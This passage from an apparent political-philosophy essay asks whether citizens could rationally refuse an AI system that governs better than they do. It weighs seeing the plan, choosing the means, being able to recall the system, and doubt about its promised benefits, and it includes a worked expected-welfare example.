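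But people often discover their aims by looking at the means of achieving them. A legislature might tell the machine to save as many lives as possible and then learn that this requires closing every maternity ward on the islands. Nobody voted for that, and most members might have put the islands first if they had thought of them. So the legislature needs to see the plan and revise its instructions before the wards close.

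People can also care more about choosing the means than about setting the goal. Stilz wants an international climate authority to have limited powers, so that peoples can still organise their institutions according to their own priorities. Such an authority could cap a country's total emissions and let the country choose between taxing petrol, building railways and eating less beef. Many citizens would rather lose control of the total than have somebody else decide what they eat.

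### Going back, and doubting the promise

Citizens may also refuse a better ruler because they could not get rid of him later. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, defend democracy partly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly to do this, even if they don't know in advance which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this ability becomes more valuable when the future is more uncertain and when mistakes are harder to undo, for instance under a dictator who lives for a very long time.

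Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of raising incomes by 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of lowering them by 30 per cent. If the country must keep it for ten years, the expected gain in well-being is only about 0.005 a year. If the country can drop it after one bad year, the expected gain averages about 0.069 a year. The right to drop the system is therefore worth about 0.064 a year, or roughly 6 per cent of income, even to somebody for whom *a* is zero.

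So this is an instrumental reason, and it isn't part of the value of authorship. The survey figures may already include it, so anyone who starts with the American figure of 219 per cent and adds something for reversibility is probably counting it twice.

Being able to take a power back can also preserve some authorship, as in Lovett and Zuehl's example of elders whom a community could remove. To separate this reason from the instrumental one, suppose everyone knows the system will never make a decision bad enough to justify removing it. An instrumentalist would then give up no welfare for the right to remove it, but someone who values authorship might still want that right.

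Doubt about whether the promised benefits will arrive is also an instrumental concern. If citizens think the health-budget system has a one in three chance of saving a thousand lives a year, and will otherwise save nobody, they should expect it to save about 333 a year. They might refuse the system at 333 and accept it at a thousand without changing how much they value self-government. Goldstein and Salib say that public policy cannot assume a perfect AI ruler. This is sensible advice to a government, but it is not an objection to the critics' thought experiment.

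Outside the thought experiment, a country that doubts the company's promise can ask for a trial. One year of budgets would not prove much, but if the system saves a thousand lives a year, evidence will soon build up, and the country would have little reason to cancel the contract even if it could. A company that insists on ten years without recall should therefore have to explain why. It might say that some spending, such as training more nurses, takes years to save anyone. That would justify judging the nursing programme later, but not giving up the power to cancel everything else.
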